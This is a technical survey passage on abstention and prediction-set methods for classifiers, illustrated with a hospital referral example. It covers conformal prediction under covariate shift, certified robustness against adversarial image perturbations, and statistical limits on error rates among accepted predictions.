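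Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients that leaves the probability of each label given the features unchanged. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration case by w(x), the density of its features in the new data divided by their density in the old data. It also includes the new patient's weight, assigned to a score of infinity.

Suppose one of 100 calibration patients is a child, but children make up 30% of patients at a new clinic, and nothing else about the mix has changed. Each child gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30 and each adult about 0.7, so the calibration weights add up to 100. A new child has 30/130, or 23%, of the total weight. This is more than α = 0.1, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. The hospital therefore refers every child, which is sensible when it has calibrated on only one. For a new adult,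 the calibration child has about 30% of the total weight, also more than α, so the threshold can't be lower than that child's score.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found the same behaviour in regression. With one exception, reweighting kept coverage near or above the target on the cases it answered, but it did so by abstaining on others. Under moderate shift, it abstained more when a few calibration cases held most of the weight, even with exact weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the weights to reduce the influence of such cases and compensates by targeting slightly higher coverage.

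In practice the hospital has to estimate the weights, and the estimates can make coverage worse. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested several ways of estimating them in *KMM-CP*, using five molecular classification tasks with the most unusual 15% of molecules as the test set. The table shows the gap between actual and target coverage in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%. Logistic weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old molecules from new ones. Matched weights have an upper limit and are chosen to make the weighted old molecules resemble the new ones as closely as possible.

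| Dataset | No weights | Logistic weights | Matched weights | Matched weights, half the molecules answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV (blocking the virus) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Logistic weights nearly eliminated the problem on Tox21 but increased the error on HIV by 11 points. The last column is the most accurate, but it covers only the half of the test molecules that most resemble the calibration data, so part of the improvement comes from declining the harder half. This selection responds to novelty, unlike the abstention scores in the scaffold audit. On BBB-Martins, coverage was still 21 points from its target after the method declined half the molecules.

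If the hospital doesn't know which shift to expect, it can use the method from *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), which guarantees coverage for every shift in a family that the user specifies in advance. If the hospital specifies all changes in the proportions of a few age groups, for example, it doesn't need to estimate the new proportions. The guarantee doesn't cover shifts outside the family, such as a new scanner that alters the images within every age group.

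## Abstention under adversarial attack

Most of the abstention tests so far used inputs that nobody had altered on purpose. An attacker who can slightly alter images before they reach the hospital's classifier can make the system accept a wrong answer, or make it refer so many images it would have classified correctly that the doctor has no time left for the hard cases. A stricter abstention rule makes it harder to force a wrong answer but often easier to force needless referrals.

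### Rejecting when nearby predictions disagree

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* tests a rule called consistency-based rejection. The rule searches within a small distance c of the received image for a version that the classifier assigns to another class, and rejects the image if it finds one. This is a threshold on the robust radius r, because the rule accepts an image only if r is larger than c. The search is a short attack, ten steps long in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so it can miss a nearby change of class.

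Suppose a classifier correctly labels an image at distance r from the decision boundary and rejects any image within c of the boundary. An attacker can change the image by at most B. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to move the image at least c past the boundary, which takes a change of at least r + c. To get the image rejected, the attacker only has to move it to within c of the boundary, which can take as little as r − c. For example, let r be 7 colour steps, c be 2 and B be 8. Without the rejection rule, a change of 7 produces a wrong answer. With the rule, an accepted wrong answer needs a change of at least 9, which exceeds the attacker's limit, but a change of 5 may be enough to get the image rejected.

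The paper turns this into a theorem for two classes. Count a rejection as a failure only if the attacker's change is at most aB, where a is between 0 and 1. The failure rate is then no higher than the error rate of the same classifier without rejection under changes of up to

max(aB + c, B − c).

If a = 0.5 and c = B/4, this maximum is 0.75B, so the rule protects the classifier as if the attacker had three quarters of the budget. If a is close to 1, the first term exceeds B and the rule may do more harm than good. For some data, no other rejection rule does better than this bound.

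### The cost of rejecting slightly altered images

Earlier studies of rejection under attack counted every rejection of an altered image as a success, so a system could score well by rejecting all of them. CCAT, a 2020 method that trains a network to assign low confidence to attacked images, rejected only 1.82% of unaltered handwritten digits and reached 75.50% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.4. But for 99.30% of the digits, some change of 0.02 or less, a twentieth of that limit, was enough to make it reject, so an attacker could block nearly every automatic answer.

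A slightly altered image usually still has a clear answer, so referring it wastes the doctor's time. After a large change there may be no reliable answer, and a referral may be the best outcome available. The paper therefore makes the cost of a rejection fall, or at least not rise, with the size s of the change. One version is

cost of rejection = (1 − s/B)^t.

With t = 2, a rejection has a loss of 0.56 when the change to the image uses a quarter of the attacker's budget, and 0.06 when it uses three quarters. A wrong answer always has a loss of 1. The total robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can force on each image, averaged over all images.

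The next table gives this loss for CIFAR-10. In every column except the last, the attack can change each colour value by up to 8/255. Every method rejects about 5% of the correctly classified validation images. AT is plain adversarial training, and TRADES is the variant described earlier.

| Training and rejection rule | Only rejections of unaltered images cost 1 | Rejections after changes up to 0.05B also cost 1 | Falling cost, t = 2 | Falling cost, attack of 16/255 |
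|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, low top probability | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, low top probability | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| AT, consistency | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.836 |
| TRADES, consistency | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.787 |

Under attack, consistency-based rejection beats a threshold on the top probability for both kinds of training, although the radius had no consistent lead on unaltered images. The attacks were tailored to the rejection rules. Some searched for small changes that trigger a rejection, and others for wrong answers stable enough to pass the check. A stronger attack could still raise any of these losses.

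The consistency rule did worse than rejecting on low top probability in one setting on handwritten digits (0.130 against 0.075 for TRADES). Digits with small changes are easy to classify correctly, and the rule tends to reject those with larger changes, which is still penalized somewhat when t = 2.

These figures date from 2023, and better networks have since surpassed them. A classifier that never rejects has a total robust loss of one minus its robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so its loss without a rejection rule would be about 0.25, although RobustBench uses a different set of attacks. Adding the rule to such a model might lower its loss.

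### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing replaces the search for a nearby change of class with a statistical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and answers with the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this class, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If an attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance B, the probability is still at least

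Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The worst case is a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the direction of attack. If it lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, a share p of the noisy copies fall on the image's side. Moving the image a distance B towards the boundary reduces that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). No other boundary allows a larger reduction for the same p and B. The class keeps its majority as long as B is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

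With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. An attack of size 0.5 leaves the class with at least 61% of the votes. With p = 0.8, the same attack could reduce its share to 44%, so the system abstains.

The system has to estimate p from a finite number of copies and use a cautious lower limit. If 100 copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 0.75. If 1,950 copies agree, the limit rises to 0.996 and the radius to 1.35. A large certified radius therefore takes many runs of the network.

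*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applied this to 2,048 ImageNet photographs, using 50 copies of each to choose its label and 1,950 to certify it. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.5.

| Required certified distance | Accepted | Accepted and right | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 60.00% | 76.2% |
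| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 80.0% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 82.6% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 87.1% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | 90.3% |

Predictions with larger certified distances are more often right, as in the experiments on the robust radius. But the certificate only guarantees that a prediction is stable, and almost a tenth of the predictions certified at a distance of 0.75 are wrong.

An attacker can still force referrals, because moving an image by B can shorten its certified distance by up to B. An image is therefore safe from a forced referral only if its certified distance was at least 2B before the attack. For attacks of size 0.25, the system accepts 64.91% of unaltered images, but only the 54.65% certified at 0.50 are guaranteed to stay accepted under attack.

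### A proof that abstention helps

Consistency checks and smoothing both assume that a small change to the image does limited damage, but a deep network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a very large change in its internal features. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) models this with an attacker who can move the features any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace.

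They proved that under this attack, every classifier that always answers has at least one vulnerable class. For nearly all images of that class, the attacker succeeds with a probability of almost one half. This is because the classifier must assign every point in an enormous ball around the data in feature space to some class, so at least one class gets no more than half the volume. Moving an image of that class a random distance in a random direction takes it to a roughly random point in the ball, which belongs to another class about half the time or more. Reshaping the boundary to protect this class takes space from the others.

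A classifier that can abstain doesn't have to label the empty space. Balcan and colleagues use a rule that finds the nearest training example in feature space, gives its class if it is within a distance τ, and otherwise abstains. The attacker then succeeds only if the random line passes within τ of a training example from another class. With n features and m training examples, the probability of this is at most about

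m(kτ/D)^(n−1),

where D is the distance to the nearest training example of another class and k is a constant. With 100 features, halving τ divides the bound by 2⁹⁹.

A small τ also makes the rule abstain on more ordinary images, because fewer of them have a training example that close. Balcan and colleagues propose learning τ from data to balance these abstentions against errors under attack. Their proof requires that the classes be well separated in feature space and that the attacker not choose the direction in which the features move. An attacker who could choose it would move the features straight to a training example of another class.

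### Conformal coverage under attack

A conformal method sets its threshold q from the scores of unaltered calibration images. An attack raises the nonconformity score of the true label, so more true labels score above q and are left out of their prediction sets. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured the resulting drop in coverage for ordinary networks with a coverage target of 90%, averaging over 50 random splits into calibration and test images.

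| Dataset | Attack size (straight-line distance) | Coverage under attack | Coverage with scores averaged over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 27.27% | 86.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 29.24% | 87.10% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 38.02% | 88.12% |

The attacks are very small. Spreading a distance of 0.125 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by about 0.6 on the 0–255 scale.

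An attack can do more harm under the single-label rule than the loss of coverage suggests. In the earlier example, the image with probabilities of 0.85 for malignant and 0.15 for benign gets the set {malignant}. If an attacker reverses the probabilities, the set becomes {benign}. This set still contains only one label, so the rule does not abstain and the hospital accepts the wrong answer.

The last column of the table shows results for networks trained on noisy images, with scores averaged over noisy copies of each image. The threshold is still not adjusted for an attack, but coverage falls only two to three points short of its target.

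### Raising the threshold to allow for an attack

To restore the guarantee, suppose that no attack of size B can raise any label's score by more than M. The original image x and the altered image x̃ then satisfy

S(x̃, y) ≤ S(x, y) + M

for every label y. The repaired set contains every label whose score on the altered image is at most q + M. If the ordinary set for the original image would have contained the true label, then S(x, y) ≤ q, so S(x̃, y) ≤ q + M and the repaired set contains it too. The ordinary set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, and therefore so does the repaired one.

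Subtracting M from each test score and keeping q gives the same set as adding M to q. Each reduced score is a lower bound on the score before the attack. Alternatively, the method can replace every calibration score with the highest value it could reach under attack and compute q from those values.

The repair can add labels to an image's ordinary set but never removes any. In the earlier two-class example with 19 calibration scores and q = 0.70, an image needs a top probability above 0.70 to get a single label. If M = 0.1, it needs more than 0.80, so the hospital refers images with top probabilities between 0.70 and 0.80 even if nobody is attacking. If M = 0.3, the threshold reaches 1, every set holds both labels and the hospital refers every image. The repair can increase acceptance only when some ordinary sets are empty, because an empty set may gain a single label.

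A hospital can also leave its sets unchanged and compute a lower bound on coverage under attack. To do this, it counts the calibration scores that are at most q − M and divides by n + 1. With M = 0.1, 17 of the 19 scores are at most 0.60, so coverage under attack is at least 17/20, or 85%. With M = 0.3, the bound is 75%.

For an ordinary deep network, it is hard to find a useful bound M on how much an attack can raise a score. Gendler and colleagues obtain one by smoothing. They average each label's score over copies of the input with added noise of standard deviation σ, then apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. An attack of size B can raise the result by at most B/σ, so M = B/σ. They recommend σ = 2B, which makes M = 0.5 on the transformed scale. A threshold of 0.70 on the average score then rises to 0.85, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.70) + 0.5) = 0.85. More noise reduces M, which shrinks the prediction sets, but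 it also makes the classifier less accurate, which enlarges them.

In experiments, the repair brought coverage to slightly above 90% on all three datasets. It produced larger prediction sets than smoothing alone, whose sets were already larger than ordinary ones because the noise-trained networks are less accurate.

### Fewer noisy copies per image

The proof assumes that the exact average over the noise is known, but Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that the guarantee therefore holds only as the number of copies approaches infinity. They cite later work showing that the prediction sets include every possible label once the method corrects for sampling error. CAS, a 2024 method, reduced this problem by using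 the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of just their average, but it still needed thousands of copies.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski simplify the estimation by recording only whether each label's probability reaches a cut-off t for each noisy copy. A label enters the set if its probability reaches t for at least 60% of the copies. Calibration chooses the highest t that lets enough true labels into the set, about 90% of them for a 90% target.

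To allow for an attack, the method lowers the required share of yes votes. With B = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − 0.5) = 0.40.

If the true label gets at least 60% of the votes on the original image, it gets at least 40% on any altered version, so requiring 40% preserves the coverage. The same calculation works for every image, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test image. The system must still account for randomness in the vote counts, but an exact confidence interval for a share of yes votes is narrower than the intervals CAS needs.

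Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduce the number of copies to one. They add noise once to every calibration image and once to each new image, then apply ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target. An attack can lower coverage from 1 − α′ to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − B/σ), so the hospital sets 1 − α′ high enough for this to equal the coverage it wants. For 90% coverage and σ = 0.5, the formula gives these targets:

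| Attack size B | Coverage target to set | Fewest calibration images for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 1.00 | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

With 19 calibration images, the hospital in the example could not protect itself even against attacks of size 0.25, because every prediction set would contain every label.

The one-copy guarantee averages over the random noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the guarantee, so the system has to draw new noise for every image and keep it secret until the image is submitted. The prediction sets also vary more from one draw to the next than with 150 copies. A hospital that ran the same image twice might get one label the first time and accept the image, then get two labels the second time and refer it.

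Another approach uses a network's Lipschitz constant, L, instead of noise. The network's output can't change by more than L times the change in its input, so when the output is the score, M is at most LB, and one run of the network is enough. Massena and others proposed this in 2025 for networks built to have a small L. A verification program can compute similar bounds for ordinary networks if they are fairly simple. Both approaches need access to the network's internals, and their published results cover attacks about a tenth as large as those in the smoothing studies. At a distance of 0.02, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report prediction sets half the size of those from a verifier.

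| Method | Network runs per image | Guarantee | Reported set sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues | 256 (CIFAR) or 64 (ImageNet) | Covers attacks up to B only if the averages are exact | Larger than ordinary sets, and every label after correction for sampling |
| CAS | 2,000 or more | Covers attacks up to B, including sampling error | All 1,000 labels on ImageNet at a 90% target with 2,000 runs |
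| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | About 150 on CIFAR-10 | Covers attacks up to B, including sampling error | Smaller than CAS on two image datasets and one graph dataset |
| One noisy copy | 1 | Covers attacks up to B on average over the noise | Similar to the 60% voting method with 64 to 128 runs |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 1 | Covers attacks up to B without using noise | Larger than with one noisy copy at small attack sizes on CIFAR-10 |

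The time saved matters most for large models. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that processing 1,000 ImageNet images takes 33 seconds with one copy of each and 71 minutes with 128 copies, using a large vision model that first removes the noise from each image. They also warn against judging methods by average set size alone. A method that returns one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest averages 500.5 labels, far more than a method that always returns 100. Yet the single-label rule could accept half the images with the first method and none with the second.

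### Altered calibration data

These guarantees assume that the attacker can alter new images but not the calibration set. An attacker who can lower some calibration scores lowers q, and true labels then drop out of the sets even for unaltered images.

If the hospital knows that at most k calibration scores are false, it can protect the threshold by moving it k places up the sorted list. At most k of the scores up to that place are false, so enough genuine ones remain to keep the threshold at or above its proper value. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is the 901st score, and allowing for 20 false scores moves it to the 921st. With 19 images, allowing for one false score moves the threshold from the 18th score to the 19th, and allowing for two makes every prediction set include every label. This adjustment doesn't help if the attacker has altered the training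 data, because the classifier itself may then be wrong.

### Proxy certificates

Smoothing a large model's predictions takes thousands of runs per image, even though most images have not been attacked. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) replace most of these runs with a quick test, called a proxy certificate, and use conformal calibration to limit how often the test is wrong. The test adds noise to the image once, and the prediction passes if the network's probability for the label exceeds a threshold λ.

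To choose λ, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. An image that passes the cheap test but fails the full certificate counts as a possible false approval. They choose the lowest λ that keeps the share of these images, with a small addition for the finite sample, at or below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − B/σ).

This limit is lower than α because an attack can raise the chance that an image passes the low-compute test. With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% for attacks of size 0.14 and 0.4% for attacks of size 0.50.

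This guarantees that for at most 5% of future images, on average, the system approves a prediction that an attack has changed. Full smoothing, by contrast, certifies each accepted image separately, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The next table gives results for the ResNet-50 used for the smoothing figures above.

| Attack size | Limit used in calibration | Accepted | Selective accuracy | Measured false approvals |
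|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 56.11% | 86.5% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 46.29% | 90.1% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 29.01% | 96.7% | 0.26% |

At a size of 0.75, the limit would be about 0.08%, which requires at least 1,200 calibration images. This is probably why there is no result for that size.

The proxy accepts fewer images than full smoothing at every attack size, but at similar acceptance rates the two methods select correct predictions almost equally well. The proxy accepts 56.11% of images with a selective accuracy of 86.5%, while smoothing at a distance of 0.50 accepts 54.65% with 87.1%. At acceptance rates of about 46%, the selective accuracies are 90.1% and 90.3%. For a hospital worried about ordinary errors rather than attacks, the 1,950 certification runs therefore offer almost no benefit over using one noisy probability.

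The paper reports a 1,950-fold reduction in runs, but this excludes the 50 runs that choose the label. Including them, the proxy needs 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, about 39 times fewer. A version that needs less computation takes both the label and the approval from one noisy copy. Its guarantee limits how often the system approves a label from the noisy copy that differs from the prediction for the original image.

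The system can also run the full certificate only on the images that the proxy rejects. At an attack size of 0.14, this takes an average of 829 runs and accepts 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing. The extra 2.29 points are all measured false approvals, which are images that the proxy accepts but the full certificate would have rejected.

The 5% limit applies to all images, not just those the system accepts. At an attack size of 0.50, the system accepts only 29.01% of images, so under the guarantee an attack could have changed the predictions for up to about 17% of them. The measured rate is about 0.9% of accepted predictions.

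The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so the error rate can exceed 5% for a particular set. With a vision transformer and no attack, the measured rate was 5.79%. The error rate can also exceed 5% within a rare class, as with conformal sets that use a single threshold. If its patients change, the hospital can recalibrate the proxy on recent images without waiting for diagnoses, because the full certificate doesn't need the true labels.

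## Robustness rules and conformal rules on the same predictions

The clearest comparison would apply both rules to the same classifier and test cases. A search found no such study, so the comparison has to be indirect.

Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, come closest to comparing the two kinds of rule on the same predictions. They train a group of decision trees on random resamples of the training data and create neighbours of each test case by moving it part of the way towards nearby training examples. One score measures how well the trees agree across the neighbourhood, and another measures how steady each tree's answer is. If ten trees split five to five in the same way at every neighbour, the agreement score is −0.11 (0 is the level expected by chance) and the steadiness score is 1. If all ten trees switch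 classes together within the neighbourhood, agreement is 1 and steadiness is low. Abstaining on the cases that rank worst on the two scores worked about as well as existing rejection methods, none of which was conformal.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) runs both kinds of method on the same data. It compares label sets built from several distributions, as in a credal classifier, with adaptive conformal sets built from the average of those distributions. But it evaluates them by coverage and set size, which don't measure how often the single-label sets are right.

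The two rules have a similar form. Contamination robustness is the amount of contamination at which a second class enters the credal classifier's answer, and in conformal prediction a second label enters the prediction set when α becomes small enough. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that a two-class conformal rule accepts an input when α is at least the smaller of its two p-values and below the larger. If an image has p-values of 0.40 and 0.06, the hospital accepts it at any α from 0.06 up to, but not including, 0.40. Below 0.06 the set holds both labels, and at 0.40 or above it is empty. A credal classifier never returns an empty set, because the original model always predicts something.

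### What the public-dataset results imply

Detavernier and De Bock ran no conformal method on their public datasets, but their tables show how one would have ranked the predictions on the 10 of 14 datasets that have two classes. On these, a conformal rule that scores each class by one minus its predicted probability, with the same threshold for both classes, rejects inputs in the order of their top probabilities. The published area for the top probability is therefore also the area for this rule, apart from ties.

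The same reasoning applies to total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities of ten retrained classifiers. With two classes, it ranks cases in the same order as the averaged top probability, so its area can represent that of a conformal rule that uses the averaged probability. The next table relies on this inference from the published tables. It shows how often local robustness has the larger area and gives average areas for the ten datasets.

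| Classifier and training data | Local robustness beats top probability | Local robustness beats averaged probability | Area, top probability | Area, averaged probability | Area, local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, full training set | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10, with one tie | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.914 |
| Generative forest, full training set | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.933 |
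| Naive Bayes, 50 noisy cases | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.886 |

With naive Bayes and full training sets, local robustness beats the top probability more often than it loses to it, but its average is lower because three of its four losses are larger than any of its wins. On SPECT Heart it trails by 0.055. Neither rule has a convincing advantage in this setting.

With forests, local robustness leads the top probability by 0.061 on average, but more than half of the total lead comes from two closely related student-performance datasets. On the other eight datasets, the average lead is 0.034. Retraining the forest ten times and averaging the probabilities removes almost two thirds of the overall gap, so a hospital with a conformal rule could get most of the improvement this way while keeping its rule.

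The type of robustness also matters. Global robustness, which contaminates the joint distribution instead of its parts, beats the top probability on only two of the ten datasets with naive Bayes, on seven with forests, and on four with 50 noisy cases. A robustness rule of this type can therefore do considerably worse than a conformal one.

One can partly check this reading of the tables, because with two classes the top probability, the margin and the entropy should have identical areas. With full training sets they do. With 50 noisy cases, they differ by up to 0.008 on the student data, probably because naive Bayes, given 29 features, produces many probabilities so close to 1 that rounding decides their order. Differences of that size between robustness and probability therefore mean little in this setting.

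The published classifiers also used all the available training cases. A split conformal rule would have to hold some back for calibration, which would probably make its classifier slightly less accurate. With the noisy training data, a conformal rule calibrated on similarly noisy cases would also lose its coverage guarantee, because the test cases have no added noise, but its ranking would still be the one in the table. The inference doesn't extend to the four datasets with more classes or to conformal rules with a separate threshold for each class, because in those cases the rule can reject inputs in a different order.

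### Ten images under both rules

An invented example shows why the two rules disagree. A hospital trains a naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant lesions, using one feature, the lesion's visible pattern, which has ten possible values. It then tests the classifier on one new image of each pattern, and each rule refers four of the ten images. For the conformal rule, suppose calibration gives q = 0.77, so every image with a top probability of 0.77 or less gets both labels and is referred. The robustness rule refers images whose local robustness is below 0.04.

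| Pattern | Benign training cases | Malignant training cases | Prediction | Top probability | Local robustness | Correct? | Referred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 30 | Benign | 0.91 | 0.158 | Yes | Neither |
| B | 40 | 280 | Malignant | 0.88 | 0.145 | Yes | Neither |
| C | 200 | 70 | Benign | 0.74 | 0.089 | Yes | Conformal rule |
| D | 90 | 220 | Malignant | 0.71 | 0.087 | No | Conformal rule |
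| E | 160 | 110 | Benign | 0.59 | 0.037 | Yes | Both |
| F | 100 | 150 | Malignant | 0.60 | 0.038 | No | Both |
| G | 80 | 20 | Benign | 0.80 | 0.050 | Yes | Neither |
| H | 18 | 90 | Malignant | 0.83 | 0.058 | Yes | Neither |
| I | 11 | 1 | Benign | 0.92 | 0.010 | No | Robustness rule |
| J | 1 | 29 | Malignant | 0.97 | 0.026 | Yes | Robustness rule |

Each rule accepts six images and gets five of them right. They agree on E and F, where both classes are common and nearly equally likely, and disagree on four images:

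- Pattern C is common, and about a quarter of these lesions are malignant. A small change to the model wouldn't alter the prediction, so the robustness rule accepts it. The conformal rule refers it because of the estimated 26% chance of error.
- Pattern D is similar, but this time the prediction is wrong. The classifier has seen 310 such lesions, so its estimate of a 29% chance of error is fairly reliable. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which robustness to changes in the model doesn't detect.
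- Pattern I is rare. The classifier estimates an 8% chance of error from only 12 lesions, and a 95% confidence interval for the true benign share runs from about 62% to almost 100%. The conformal rule accepts the image because it uses the estimate as it stands, while the robustness rule refers it.
- Pattern J is also rare, but 29 of 30 lesions is strong evidence. Even the lower end of the 95% interval, about 83%, is above what the classifier estimates for C or D. The robustness rule refers J because a small contamination could still change the prediction, even though chance variation in the training sample is very unlikely to.

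Which rule would do better on many such images depends on how accurate the estimates are. If they are exact, the conformal rule would be wrong on 11.7% of the images it accepts and the robustness rule on 18.9%. The robustness rule would match the conformal rule only if the error rates on I and J averaged about 27% instead of the estimated 6%. A shift could raise them that much, for example if another hospital's benign lesions often had pattern J.

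The comparison also depends on the rejection rate. When each rule refers two images, the conformal rule refers E and F and the robustness rule refers I and J, but six of the remaining eight predictions are correct in both cases. The conformal rule is more accurate with three referrals (6/7 against 5/7) and less accurate with seven (2/3 against 3/3). The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 0.833 for the robustness rule and 0.752 for the conformal rule, although the two are equally accurate when they refer two, four, five or six images.

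### Robustness as a conformal score

Conformal prediction doesn't have to use predicted probabilities, but the score described in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) does. It measures the distance from the vector of class probabilities to the nearest boundary between classes. The score is negative when the true class has the highest probability, so a correct prediction far from the boundary counts as typical. With two classes and a top probability of 0.85, the straight-line distance is √2 × 0.35, or about 0.49. This distance still ranks images by top probability, because it measures changes to the output rather than to the input or the model.

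Replacing this distance with a robustness value produces a conformal rule that ranks by robustness. With two classes, the predicted label's score is the negative of the robustness value, and the other label's score is the robustness value itself. Correctly classified calibration cases then have negative scores, and misclassified ones have positive scores.

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the second largest. Suppose the classifier got three calibration cases wrong, with robustness values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.21. The threshold is 0.05, and the hospital accepts any image with a robustness above that. The sets keep their 90% coverage guarantee, and the hospital uses the robustness ranking to decide which images to accept.

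But the guarantee still limits how often the sets miss the true label, while the hospital wants to limit errors among the predictions it accepts. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that ordinary conformal calibration can't do this, because accuracy may not rise as the threshold becomes stricter. In the ten-image example, the robustness rule's accuracy falls from 78% with one referral to 71% with three.

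### Limiting the error rate directly

A hospital can instead choose a robustness threshold and count the errors among the labelled held-out cases that pass it. Suppose 100 cases pass a threshold fixed in advance, and all 100 predictions are correct. If the true error rate among accepted cases is e, the chance of seeing no errors is

(1 − e)¹⁰⁰.

This equals 0.05 when e = 2.95%. If the true error rate were higher, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time, so 2.95% is a 95% upper limit. When there are errors, the calculation uses the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer. One error in 100 gives a limit of 4.66%, and five give 10.2%.

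The limit depends on the number of accepted cases, so a strict threshold needs a large held-out set. Even with no errors, the hospital needs 59 accepted cases to show that the error rate is at most 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. The held-out cases have to come from the same source as future patients, and the classifier must not have trained on them. Detavernier and De Bock avoided holding cases back when they combined robustness with uncertainty, because they wanted a reliability score that didn't reduce the classifier's training data. A hospital that wants a limit on its error rate has to hold cases back.

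### Searching for a threshold

Most hospitals would want to try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most patients. The simple limit is then too low, because one of them may look good by luck. The usual correction divides the 5% risk among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, each test has a 0.5% risk, and the limit for no errors in 100 cases rises from 2.95% to 5.16%.

The next table shows an invented example with 400 held-out cases and five robustness thresholds chosen in advance. The hospital wants an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence.

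| Robustness threshold | Cases accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit for one threshold | Upper limit corrected for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 0.25 | 180 | 2 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.20 | 240 | 5 | 2.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| 0.15 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 0.10 | 350 | 14 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 7.2% |

With the correction, only the threshold of 0.25 passes, and the hospital accepts 45% of cases. It can accept more by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. If it starts at 0.30, moves down the list and stops at the first failure, it can use the uncorrected limits. The first four thresholds then pass and 0.10 fails, so the hospital uses 0.15 and accepts 75% of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates scan the possible cutoffs using the same kind of upper limit.

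No correction is necessary because the hospital can only end up with a bad threshold if the first bad one on its list passes the test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The order must be fixed before anyone looks at the labels, and the first threshold must accept enough cases. If the first threshold accepted only 40 cases, even zero errors would give a limit of 7.2%, and the hospital would have to stop there without a usable threshold.

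In the conformal calculation on the same data, a threshold of about 0.15 corresponds to α = 9/401, or 2.2%. Dividing by the 75% acceptance rate gives an estimated error rate of 3.0% among accepted cases. This is a good estimate of the average, while 4.8% is a limit that the hospital can be 95% confident of meeting.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches the calibration scores for a threshold, so the hospital doesn't have to choose a list of thresholds to test. It sorts the held-out cases by score and tests the middle one as a threshold. If the upper limit on the error rate is below the target, the method tries a more lenient threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each step halves the range, so 400 cases take nine steps. Each test gets a ninth of the 5% risk, which puts the limit for no errors in 100 cases at 5.1%. Correcting for all 400 possible thresholds would raise that limit to 8.6%.

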